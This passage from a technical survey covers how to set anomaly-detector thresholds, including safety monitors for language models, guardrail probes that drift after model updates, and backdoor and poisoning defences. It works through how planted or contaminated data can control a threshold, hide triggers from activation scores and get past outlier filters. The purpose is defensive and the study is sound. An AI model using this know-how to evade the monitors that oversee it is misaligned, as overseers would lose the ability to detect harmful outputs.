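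Another option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as the natural measure when there are many inputs to test. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the day's N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th is at most i/N times the target share, and raises alarms for the first i inputs. The threshold adjusts to how many unusual events there are that day. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the false discovery rate within the target when used with conformal p-values, even though they are dependent, again on average over samples.

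The procedure doesn't reduce the need for clean data by much. In the example above, with a target share of 10%, the defender would need about 90,000 reference scores before the procedure raised any alarms, even if all 100 attacks scored higher than every reference score. With 1,000 reference scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and about a thousand normal events a day would tie with the attacks.

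### Thresholds that maximise F1

A defender with labelled attacks can instead choose the threshold with the highest F1 score on the validation data. With TP attacks caught, FN attacks missed and FP false alarms,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

This avoids picking α by hand, but it makes the threshold depend on the share of attacks in the validation set. The table below applies the error rates from the invented web server example to 1,000 normal requests and three attack counts.

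| Radius r | False-positive rate | Miss rate | F1, 5 attacks | F1, 50 attacks | F1, 500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 2% | 8% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 24% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With the same detector and the same mix of attacks, the radius with the best F1 score is 5 when the validation set contains 5 attacks, 4 when it contains 50 and 3 when it contains 500. The corresponding miss rates are 50%, 24% and 8%. Validation sets assembled for tuning often have a far higher share of attacks than real traffic, so a threshold chosen by F1 score can produce far more false alarms in use than you would expect from the score.

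The best radius also depends on the kind of attack in the validation data. Half of the 50 attacks score above 5. If the defender had collected only the other 25, the best radius would drop from 4 to 3, even though attacks would make up a smaller share of the data.

*Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2014) shows that labelled attacks can badly mislead a detector when they shape the anomaly score itself. In a controlled experiment, the training data held two clusters of normal points and one small cluster of anomalies, and the test data added two new clusters of anomalies. Methods derived from ordinary classifiers beat a purely unsupervised detector when training and test data matched, but they failed to detect the new anomalies, while the unsupervised detector still caught about 40%. The best results came from a method that started from a description of normal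 data and used the labels only to refine it. Labels that set only the threshold can do less harm, since the score still comes from normal data, but an F1-maximising threshold lacks a guaranteed false-positive rate that would still hold when the attacks change.

### Threshold rules for monitoring language models

A monitor for a language model scores the output again after each step or turn, so it makes many decisions per conversation. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study the simplest such monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the score passes a fixed threshold. A long safe conversation gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm, so they count false alarms per output rather than per step. In effect, an output's score is its highest score at any step.

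They set the threshold in two ways. The first keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target on average. For yes-or-no errors like these, it is the same as the conformal rule. If k of the n safe calibration outputs trigger false alarms, (k + 1)/(n + 1) must be at most the target. The second keeps the rate at or below the target for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. It uses a general-purpose upper bound, but the exact binomial sum would give the same guarantee less conservatively. They compare both with two versions of a more elaborate monitor, which learns at each step how much more likely the scores so far are for an unsafe output than for a safe one, and raises an alarm when that ratio gets large.

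One experiment monitors solutions to math problems, where "unsafe" means a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct 26%, and a separate model scored each reasoning step. Two other experiments monitor harmful text. The false-positive rate stayed within its target except for one of the elaborate monitors, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. In the math experiment, the elaborate monitors caught more wrong answers overall but much later than the fixed thresholds, which raised their alarms about halfway through a solution.

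The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all unsafe outputs on one set of harmful texts, using a scoring model trained for that task. They caught less than 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers, using scores from the general safety classifier Llama Guard. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the step-scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation. At a false-positive rate near 30%, this reduced the share of wrong answers caught from over 90% to about 50%.

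These false-positive rates are far too high for a busy service. The lowest target in the mathematical comparison of scores was 5%, which would stop 50,000 of every million safe outputs. A rule that works at 5% may also work at 0.1%, given enough calibration data, but the experiments don't test how many unsafe outputs the monitors would still catch at 0.1%.

### When the scores change under a fixed threshold

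A threshold stays right only while normal inputs keep the same scores. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025), in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, monitored ship motors for overheating by comparing measured temperatures with predicted ones. On one motor, maintenance that changed the cooling shifted the measured minus predicted temperature from around 0 to around −7. The motor was running cooler than the model predicted, so a fault would have had to heat it that much more to raise an alarm. Less effective cooling would have caused false alarms. They estimate the shift and correct for it, which avoids retraining the whole model.

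An update to a language model can have the same effect on a detector that reads the model's internal activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for probes, simple linear classifiers that flag harmful prompts from those activations. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose its layer and other settings by the area under the ROC curve on held-out prompts. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They measured the false-positive rate before and after the update on a test set of other harmless prompts. Because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them, they repeated the split between the threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000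 times and averaged the results.

Across 18 such tests on 16 updates of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-following version, which raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate fell after a later update of the instruction-following version, but the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%. This second kind of failure is more dangerous because fewer alarms look like an improvement.

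Eight of the ten increases came from the first nine tests, which mostly compared base models with instruction-following ones. The second nine mostly compared successive instruction-following versions. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so Shire and Kim decline to conclude that the second kind of update is safer.

The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift that affects all scores equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and harmful scores follow the same curve 3 units higher. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts then catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold catches only 37%, close to what happened in the Mistral test, but the area stays at 0.983. Real updates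 also change the spread of the scores. In the second group of tests, Shire and Kim used the new mean and spread to reproduce the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% using the new mean alone.

The defender can check for this without labelled attacks by running the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and comparing the mean and spread of their scores with the old ones. Across many layers in the first group of tests, such a check flagged about 92% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. A check based on the area under the ROC curve flagged 2% of the cases where the rate had changed that much.

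In all nine tests of the first group, Shire and Kim reset the threshold by applying the plain quantile rule to the new scores of 1,000 stored prompts. This brought the false-positive rate, averaged over the splits, back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Tong and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds after an update, because the old scores are not a sample of the new ones. A defender could regain it by applying their correction to the new scores, provided the stored prompts still resemble those the system receives. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false-positive rate, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update.

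### The limit of the guarantee

All these guarantees assume clean normal scores. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that stray anomalies usually only make the test too cautious, but it excludes anomalies that an attacker has chosen. Even with clean data, the order-statistic rule bounds only the false-positive rate. The sum contains α, n and m, but no term for attacks. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random 1% of the time would satisfy a 1% bound while missing 99% of attacks. Tong and colleagues say they can't show that the miss rate is optimal without assumptions about the data.

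A defender can run the same calculation on labelled attacks to bound the miss rate, as Schirmer and colleagues do with wrong answers in an appendix. Their bound held, but strict targets produced many false alarms. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, a defender needs at least 59 independent labelled attacks, all of them above the threshold. The 50 in the web server example would be too few even if the detector caught every one. The guarantee would also apply only to further attacks from the same source. An adaptive attacker can respond to the threshold, and that problem calls for game theory rather than a larger sample.

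If the attacker learns the threshold and reshapes every attack to score just below it, the miss rate is 100%. The false-positive rate is still at most 1% with 95% confidence, because the normal inputs haven't changed.

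## Getting clean validation data and checking how far to trust it

Most published detectors assume the defender has some clean data, and they usually need only a small amount. But a small set is easy to contaminate, and in some cases a single unnoticed attack can determine the threshold.

### How detectors use clean data

Some detectors need clean data only for the threshold. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) looks for backdoored images sent to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. For every class, it compares the image with a sensible description and with a short label followed by a random sentence. Switching between these texts changes the match less for an image with a trigger than for a normal one. The method therefore flags any image whose match changes less than that of every image in a small clean validation set. If a smaller change means a higher anomaly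 score, the threshold is the highest score in that set.

In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) use clean texts for almost everything. They record the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on clean texts, then score a new text by how many of its activations are more than three standard deviations from the mean. They set the threshold to flag 20% of clean texts. They can tolerate this high false-positive rate because they still classify flagged texts, after pulling the activations back into a normal range also learned from clean texts. Accuracy on clean texts averaged 93.1%, compared with 94.3% for models without a backdoor.

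*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) describes a way to find planted images in a training set using a few clean images of every class. The method clusters the training images in each class and subtracts the average features of the clean images from those of each cluster. It then adds the difference to the features of clean images from other classes. If most of these images are now classified as the cluster's class, the difference probably contains a trigger. The method sets its threshold for about 5% false positives on the clean images.

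In mechanistic anomaly detection, the clean data define what counts as normal. Keenan and colleagues assume that the defender receives a finished model and a trusted set of examples but knows nothing about how the model was trained. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each example rises and falls. If a new input relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should move with theirs, so an input with a low correlation counts as anomalous. One option they suggest is to set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, such as 5%, on the trusted set.

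### The case for a small clean set

Yi and colleagues call the need for clean data "relatively easy to meet", which is reasonable for the attack they consider, in which the attacker supplies the model but not the validation texts. A company that downloads a classifier can write or collect a few hundred texts itself, and whoever planted the backdoor has no access to them.

The set can also be small enough to check by hand. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image experiments, 50 trusted images were enough to reach an area under the ROC curve of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little further improvement. A small set is also more likely to be clean by luck. If one input in a thousand is an attack, 50 random inputs have a 95% chance of all being clean, but 1,000 have only a 37% chance.

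Without clean data, a detector has to treat whatever is most common as normal. Guo and colleagues tested a version of activation clustering, Chen and colleagues' two-cluster method, that treats the smaller cluster as planted. When planted images made up 55% of the attacked class of handwritten digits, the genuine images became the smaller cluster, so the area under the method's ROC curve fell to almost zero. Guo and colleagues' own method, which had clean images, kept an area of about 1. SCAn, an older method, also had clean images but still treated the smaller group as planted, and it failed in the same way as activation clustering.

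Even clean data do not guarantee a useful threshold. Guo and colleagues set every method's threshold for 5% false positives on the clean images. When 36% of the class's images were planted, activation clustering separated planted from clean images almost perfectly in two of the digit experiments, with an area under the curve of at least 0.998. It still caught none of the planted images, because the threshold was in the wrong place.

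### How few planted points move the threshold

Suppose the defender sets the threshold so that a share α of the validation scores lies above it. A share ε of the validation set consists of attacks that the defender takes for normal inputs, and all of them score above the threshold. The normal inputs above the threshold then make up only α − ε of the set. Since normal inputs make up 1 − ε of the set in total, the false-positive rate among them is

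(α − ε) / (1 − ε).

This is lower than α, so the defender gets fewer false alarms than planned and misses more attacks. To see how many more, suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the scores of later attacks follow the same curve 3 units higher. For α = 1%, the results are:

| Attacks in the validation set, ε | False-positive rate on normal inputs | Threshold | Miss rate |
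|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.33 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 0.50% | 2.57 | 34% |
| 0.8% | 0.20% | 2.88 | 45% |
| 0.9% | 0.10% | 3.09 | 53% |

Once ε reaches α, no normal inputs are left above the threshold, and the planted points determine where it falls. With 1,000 scores and α = 1%, ten planted points push the quantile rule's threshold up to the highest normal score. If the attacker plants an eleventh, the threshold becomes the lowest planted score, which can be as high as the attacker likes. In general, if a rule leaves r scores above its threshold, the attacker needs r + 1 planted points to control the threshold.

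| Rule | Scores above the threshold | Planted points that take control |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile rule, α = 1%, 1,000 scores | 10 | 11 |
| Conformal rule, α = 1%, 1,000 scores | 9 | 10 |
| Order-statistic correction, α = 1%, δ = 5%, 1,000 scores | 4 | 5 |
| Order-statistic correction, α = 1%, δ = 5%, 300 scores | 0 | 1 |
| Niu and colleagues, any number of scores | 0 | 1 |
| Yi and colleagues, 1,000 scores | 200 | 201 |

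The order-statistic correction protects the defender from an unlucky sample by leaving fewer scores above the threshold, but having fewer scores there makes the threshold easier to manipulate. Yi and colleagues' threshold is the hardest to manipulate because they tolerate so many false alarms.

The attacker doesn't even need to know how the detector scores inputs. Suppose k of the validation inputs are random examples of the attack that will follow, where k > r. The threshold is then at least as high as the (r + 1)-th highest planted score. A new attack can raise an alarm only if its score is among the r + 1 highest of all k + 1 attacks. Every rank is equally likely, so the detector catches at most (r + 1)/(k + 1) of new attacks. With Niu and colleagues' rule, one planted image with the trigger limits detection to half of later attacks, and nine limit it to a tenth. With the quantile rule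 and 1,000 scores, the same limits take 21 and 109 planted inputs. Niu and colleagues' experiments don't reveal this weakness because they measure the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

An attacker who wants to cause false alarms can instead plant inputs with low scores. This raises the false-positive rate to α/(1 − ε), but the attacker must plant half of the validation set to double it.

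### How attacks get into data taken as clean

An attacker can contaminate validation data most directly when it comes from the same source as the training data, such as live traffic. Holding out a random part of that data doesn't help, because planted inputs end up in both parts.

Attacks can also end up in validation data without anyone planting them. The earlier defender needs about 300,000 clean scores to keep false alarms to ten a day. If those scores come from unlabelled traffic with 100 attacks per million events, about 30 of them will belong to attacks. The threshold is the highest score, so one attack can set it. At α = 1%, the same contamination would barely matter, because it would lower the false-positive rate only to 0.99%. Contamination affects strict thresholds most because so few scores determine them.

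Checking a random sample saves little work. To show with 95% confidence that attacks make up less than 1% of a large dataset, the defender has to inspect 299 random inputs and find no attacks. But 1% contamination is enough to ruin a 1% threshold. Showing that contamination is below 0.1% takes 2,995 inspections, so a defender with a few hundred validation inputs might as well inspect them all.

Inspection works only if people can recognise an attack. In what Guo and colleagues call a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. If the trigger is also faint, an inspector will see nothing wrong. Keenan and colleagues point out that in mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender must trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs. An inspector can easily check that an answer is correct, but the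 model may still have reached it in the wrong way.

In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested how well people and automatic tools can pick out clean data from poisoned datasets. They first found that the performance of five defences that rely on a clean set dropped sharply when less than 1% of that set was poisoned. Neither human inspection nor existing automatic tools selected clean data precisely enough for the defences to work, and many of the selections were worse than random. One plausible reason is that models learn triggers quickly, so a tool that selects whatever a model classifies confidently will favour planted images.

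Zeng and colleagues' method relies on poisoned examples following a different pattern from clean ones, so a model trained only on the clean part of a dataset should predict the poisoned part badly. The method searches for such a split by repeatedly training a model on the currently selected examples and adjusting the selection to increase the model's loss on the rest. The researchers report that the selected subsets contained no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. An attacker who knows the method could try to plant examples that a model trained on clean data predicts well, although these might make a weaker backdoor. The selection may also favour normal inputs that are easy to predict, and a threshold set on those would be too low for other normal inputs.

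### Trusted data that are too easy or too narrow

A validation set can contain no attacks and still differ from the inputs the detector will see. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. The trusted set held only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions, because people can reliably check answers only to easy questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter.

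The detector reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.95. But Mallen and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold could be difficult, because the threshold has to accept Alice's hard questions as normal and the trusted set contains none. Suppose the scores of Alice's easy questions have a standard deviation of 1, her hard questions score one unit higher on average, and Bob's hard questions score three units higher than Alice's hard ones. A threshold that flags 1% of the easy questions would flag 9% of Alice's hard ones, even though the area under the curve, measured only on hard questions, would be 0.98.

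Johnston and colleagues used the same split by difficulty and found a more extreme mismatch. In their science questions, the correct label was "true" for more than 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the test examples. A detector given almost only "true" examples could flag any "false" answer as unusual, regardless of who gave it. On one model, the detectors' average area under the curve for these questions was 0.52, barely better than guessing. On the same model, the average was 0.91 for a dataset about city populations that had a similar mismatch. So a label mismatch doesn't always ruin detection, and the defender can't easily predict when it will.

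Their experiment also shows how a narrow trusted set can make a detector look better than it is. In the original data, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by noticing a different name rather than faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in each role, with four of the names in Alice's role in the trusted set and the other twelve in the test. With this change, the detector they compared did worse, or at least no better, on every dataset except one. In real use, a detector that had learned the name Alice would raise false alarms whenever a new name appeared.

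### When contaminated data also shape the score

The contamination formula assumes that the planted points affect only the threshold. If the trusted set also defines the anomaly score, the planted points can make attacks look normal as well. Keenan and colleagues measured this on one backdoored image classifier by contaminating the trusted set. They tried several ways to combine the correlations into a score, including averaging over all trusted images and averaging within each class, then taking the highest class average.

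| Trusted set | Area under the ROC curve, overall average | Area under the ROC curve, highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the attacker's trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2% with the attacker's trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5% with the attacker's trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strong random noise on all images | 0.985 | 0.717 |

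The highest class average performs best on clean data but loses the most performance when the data is contaminated. This may be because planted images that share the attacker's target label are all in one class, where they make up much more than 5% of the images. Noisy images reduced its performance more than planted ones did, so a badly recorded trusted set can be worse than a slightly poisoned one.

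Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates realistic amounts of contamination. That is a fair conclusion about the scores, but the area under the curve doesn't measure the effect on the threshold. If the defender aims for 5% false positives on a trusted set in which 5% of the images carry the trigger, those images could account for all the false positives allowed, which would raise the threshold. Some of them may score as normal because they resemble each other, in which case the threshold would rise less. The experiment doesn't measure how many attacks would get through.

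For a score like Yi and colleagues', a short calculation shows how much contamination the description of normal can absorb. Suppose a share ε of the supposedly clean texts pushes one neuron's activation far above its normal range, to a distance D from the normal mean. The mean then moves up by εD, which leaves the planted texts (1 − ε)D away from it. The standard deviation grows to about D√(ε(1 − ε)), because the planted texts now account for nearly all the spread. In standard deviations, the planted texts therefore lie about

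√((1 − ε) / ε)

from the mean, however large D is. At ε = 10%, this equals 3, and the neuron no longer counts as abnormal. An attacker could therefore hide a trigger from Yi and colleagues' score with half the contamination needed to take over their 20% threshold.

### Setting a threshold on contaminated data

A defender who suspects contamination can remove the highest scores before setting the threshold. If the defender removes the top share t without looking at the inputs and then applies the quantile rule to the rest, the false-positive rate on data that were clean all along is

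t + α(1 − t).

For t = α = 1%, this is 1.99%, so the protection nearly doubles the number of false alarms. If the removed inputs were all attacks, the false-positive rate is the intended 1%. The attacker can take control only by planting more points than the number the defender removes plus the number the rule tolerates.

It is better to inspect suspicious reference inputs before removing them. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* found that stray anomalies usually make a conformal test too cautious, which causes it to miss attacks. To reduce these misses, the paper proposes spending a limited labelling budget on the most suspicious reference inputs and removing only those that a person confirms as anomalies. Only the highest scores affect the threshold, so the defender doesn't need to inspect every input. With 1,000 scores, 20 of them from attacks at the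 very top, the defender can work down from the highest score and stop after confirming about ten normal inputs, which takes about 30 inspections. But the method's guarantees do not cover attacks designed to fool it, and it can't remove an attack that the person fails to recognise.

Scholten and Günnemann (2025) allow for deliberate poisoning in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*. They study classifiers that return a set of possible labels rather than a single one. They calibrate the classifier separately on several disjoint parts of the calibration data and keep a label only if most of the resulting sets contain it. Planted points can spoil only the parts they are in, so the method can guarantee its output against a limited number of them.

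The equivalent for an anomaly detector would be to set a threshold on each part and use the median. If the parts are random, this can make the threshold easier to manipulate. Suppose a defender splits 3,000 scores into nine parts of about 333 and applies the order-statistic correction for α = 1% and δ = 5%. Each part's threshold is then its highest score, so as few as five planted points, one in each of five parts, can control the median. A single threshold on all 3,000 scores leaves about 20 scores above it, so an attacker needs about 21 planted points to control it. Splitting by source is more useful. An attacker who controls four of nine sources can't push the median above the highest threshold from the five honest sources, no matter how many points the other four contain.

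### The limits of universal detection

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that universal backdoor detection is impossible. Even with clean data, a detector can't succeed without assuming something about the attacker, except when there are very few possible inputs. Guo and colleagues call their method universal in a looser sense, because it worked against all the types of backdoor they tried.

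An example from web traffic helps explain why. The same large uploads at night can be backups on one server and a thief copying files on another. A detector with no other information must treat them the same way, so it is wrong about one of the servers. Clean examples help by showing the defender what is normal on a particular server. But they cover only a tiny part of all possible requests, so the detector still needs some assumption about which of the others are harmless. If there were only a handful of possible requests, a modest sample could include them all, which is presumably why the theorem has an exception for that case.

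Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in particular settings, as many published methods do. The theorem rules out a detector that needs no assumption about attacks. Guo and colleagues' method assumes that the features of a planted cluster will push other images into the attacker's class. A centroid detector assumes that attacks lie further from the centres than normal inputs do. A defender can test such an assumption against known attacks, but the theorem gives no error rate for any particular detector, so the defender can't use it to work out how many attacks a given threshold will miss.

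### Checking a validation set

The most useful check is to record where each part of the validation set came from, when it was collected and who could have added to it or changed it. A recording that engineers made while commissioning a plant, before connecting it to a network, deserves more trust than last week's traffic. But it may be out of date, so the defender may have to choose between clean data and data that resemble current use.

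The defender can compare validation data from separate sources. If two sources each contribute half the scores and their normal inputs are alike, there is about a 1 in 500 chance that the ten highest scores all come from the same source. If that happens, the defender should inspect those ten inputs. The normal inputs may simply differ between the sources, but then using a single threshold for both is questionable anyway.

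The defender can also remove the highest scores, recompute the threshold and see how far it moves. With 1,000 clean scores from a standard normal distribution and α = 1%, removing the top ten lowers the threshold from about 2.3 to 2.05. If an attacker plants eleven of the scores at 6, removing the top ten lowers it from 6 to about 2.3. A drop that large means that a few inputs kept the threshold high, and the defender can inspect them one by one. An attacker can avoid such a drop by planting scores only slightly above the normal ones, but this raises the threshold by less, so later attacks also have to look more normal.

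## Tuning and retraining on data the attacker can write to

A defender can inspect a few hundred validation inputs by hand, but a detector may need hundreds of thousands of training inputs, which is too many to inspect. Often, therefore, an attacker can add to the training data while the defender tunes on a small trusted set that the attacker can't change. If the poisoned data changes which settings work best, retuning after the attack might undo some of the damage.

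### Choosing the settings again after the attack

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, measured how much a new search helps. Their models are classifiers, which learn to tell labelled classes apart, rather than anomaly detectors. The setting they study is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder for a few training points to move the model. Training with the common L₂ penalty minimises

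L(D, w) + (e^λ / 2)‖w‖²,

where L is the loss, D the training data, w the model's weights and λ the setting. If λ is too low, a little poison can move the model a long way. If it is too high, the model fits even clean data badly.

With P for the planted points and V for the trusted set, the attack becomes a problem with two levels:

min over λ, max over P, of L(V, w\*),

where w\* minimises L(D ∪ P, w) + (e^λ / 2)‖w‖².

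The lower level is ordinary training on the poisoned data. At the upper level, the attacker picks P to raise the loss on the trusted set and the defender picks λ to lower it. The attacker knows everything, including the trusted set, and accounts for the defender refitting the model and choosing λ again. Earlier attacks of this kind held λ fixed, so they tested a defender who never retunes.

Nobody can solve the problem exactly for a model of any size, so Carnerero-Cano and colleagues search for a solution through repeated small adjustments. They start with copies of real training images, give them the wrong labels, and train the model for 140 to 800 steps. Working backwards through those steps, they calculate how a slight change to each planted pixel, or to λ, would affect the loss on the trusted set. They adjust the pixels slightly to raise the loss and λ to lower it, then train again.

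They tried this on three pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 0s and 8s, with 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted ones. Planted images replaced up to 35% of the training set. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, they compared four ways of setting λ:

| Regularisation | Test error without an attack | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
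| Fixed, cross-validated on clean data | Low | Rises sharply |
| Fixed at a large value | Higher, because the model underfits | Rises moderately |
| Chosen again on the trusted set | Low | Rises moderately |

The second row matters most for tuning because it describes a defender who tunes carefully once, on clean data, and keeps the result. That defender did badly. When the defender could retune λ, its value rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off. Small neural networks showed the same pattern, with a larger benefit from regularisation.

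The same group had already found this pattern for logistic regression. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, advise organisations that train on untrusted data to adjust their hyperparameters regularly.

The protection may be weaker than it looks, because the search finds only a local solution and the attacker's part of it gets harder when λ also changes. A better search might do more damage. A larger trusted set doesn't always help either, since this attacker can see it. When λ was retuned, smaller trusted sets gave lower test errors on two of the three image tasks.

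A trusted set would probably help an anomaly detector less than a classifier, especially if it contains only normal data. A classifier's trusted set contains every class, so poison that shifts the boundary shows up as errors. Poison that widens what a detector accepts causes no errors on normal inputs, and may even reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, normal data lay around 0 and 10, and 2% of the training data were attack points around 20. On clean normal data, the two-component mixture fitted to the contaminated data has an average log-likelihood of −2.31, and the three-component mixture has −2.13. A defender who chose between them using trusted normal data would therefore still pick the three-component mixture, whose extra component covers the attack. To notice the problem, the defender needs labelled attacks in the trusted set that resemble the planted ones.

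### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated plant data

Ozbek and colleagues gave their water-treatment detectors the advantage of a trusted validation set with labelled attacks. They contaminated only the training data, and after every refit they chose the threshold with the best F1 score on the validation set.

The experiments used three methods to contaminate the training data. Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the data that the detector takes as normal. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise adds random noise to some of the normal records without changing the number of records. Each method was tested at 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training data, for a total of twelve combinations. The table gives each detector's largest loss across these combinations.

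| Detector | What the score measures | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABOD | Spread of the angles to nearby training points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| LOF | Local density compared with that of the neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM-AE | Neural network's error in reproducing 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
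| AE | Neural network's error in reproducing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| CBLOF | Distance to a large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| MCD | Distance from a centre fitted to the most typical data | 0.726 | 0.126 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a fitted boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| HBOS | Rarity of each feature's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
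| Isolation forest | Ease of separating a record by random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that compare an input with a few nearby training points did very well with clean training data but very badly when it was contaminated. Random injection of 1% cut the F1 score of KNN from 0.848 to about 0.335, and ABOD, LOF and KNN each missed more than about 70% of attacks in at least one setting. The detectors that summarise the whole training set using a few directions, histograms or random splits changed little. The isolation forest was perfectly stable, but it missed 42% of attacks even with clean training data.

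Ozbek and colleagues split most of the records at random, which probably made the nearby-point detectors look worse. Like cross-validation with random folds, a random split puts near-copies of the same data on both sides. Injecting 1% adds about 2,800 attack records, and KNN treats any near-copies of them in the test set as normal. The experiment therefore resembles a repeat of an attack that contaminated the training data more than a new attack.

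The size of the attack pool may also explain why similarity-targeted injection did little harm to these detectors at low rates but severe harm at 10%. By the study's counts, the pool held about 38,000 attack records, and a 10% injection takes about 28,000 of them, so the "closest" records make up nearly three quarters of the pool. Feature noise hardly mattered at any level, but this was a mild test because the noise's standard deviation was only 15% of each feature's own.

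The two neural detectors also had an advantage in tuning. Ozbek and colleagues chose their final configurations by a validation score that combined F1 on clean training data with F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which is one of the twelve conditions they then tested. They tuned no other detector this way, and left most of them at or near their default settings. The selection therefore partly accounts for the neural detectors' results under similarity-targeted injection, which makes the comparison with the other detectors under that contamination uneven. But this bias favours the neural detectors, so it can't explain why they lost more than PCA or the one-class SVM. They also did worst under random injection, which played no direct part in the selection.

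Including contamination in the tuning score is still sensible, provided the defender does it for every candidate and tests the winner on a different kind of contamination. The better choice of detector also depends on how likely contamination is. LSTM-AE's F1 is 0.068 higher than PCA's on clean data, but PCA's is 0.329 higher if each detector suffers its largest loss from contamination. On these figures, PCA has the higher expected F1 once the chance of such contamination exceeds about one in six.

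### Attacks that survive outlier removal

Running an outlier filter over the training data before fitting works against crude contamination, but an attacker can design injected records to pass the filter. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) search for the records that would do the most damage among those the filter would keep. They also place the injected records close together, so that each makes the others look less unusual.

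The second trick works, for example, against a filter that removes any point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. The filter would remove a single point planted in an empty region, but it would keep six points planted at the same spot, because each has five neighbours at distance zero.

They again targeted classifiers. With 3% poison, the test error rose from 3% to 24% on a spam-filtering dataset and from 12% to 29% on a film-review dataset, despite the filters. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that the method takes too much computation for many practical attacks. They also point out that stronger regularisation made the outlier filters less effective in some of these experiments, which complicates their own advice. A defender who uses both should therefore test them together.

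For a centroid detector, a filter with a fixed radius r limits the damage from one refit. The planted points have to lie within r of the old centre, so if they make up 3% of the training data, they can move the new centre by at most 0.03r beyond where the normal data would put it. But the next filter uses the new centre, so the attacker can move it again at the next refit.

### How far repeated retraining can move a centre

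Kloft and Laskov calculate how far an attacker can move the centre of their centroid detector this way. The detector starts from the mean of n clean points, keeps its radius r fixed, and updates the centre after every point it accepts as normal. The attacker can only add points, but always knows the centre and radius. If the planned attack lies three radii from the centre, the centre has to move two radii towards it for the detector to accept it.

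The attacker's best move is always to send a point at the edge of the current ball, on the side facing the attack, because the detector discards anything further out.

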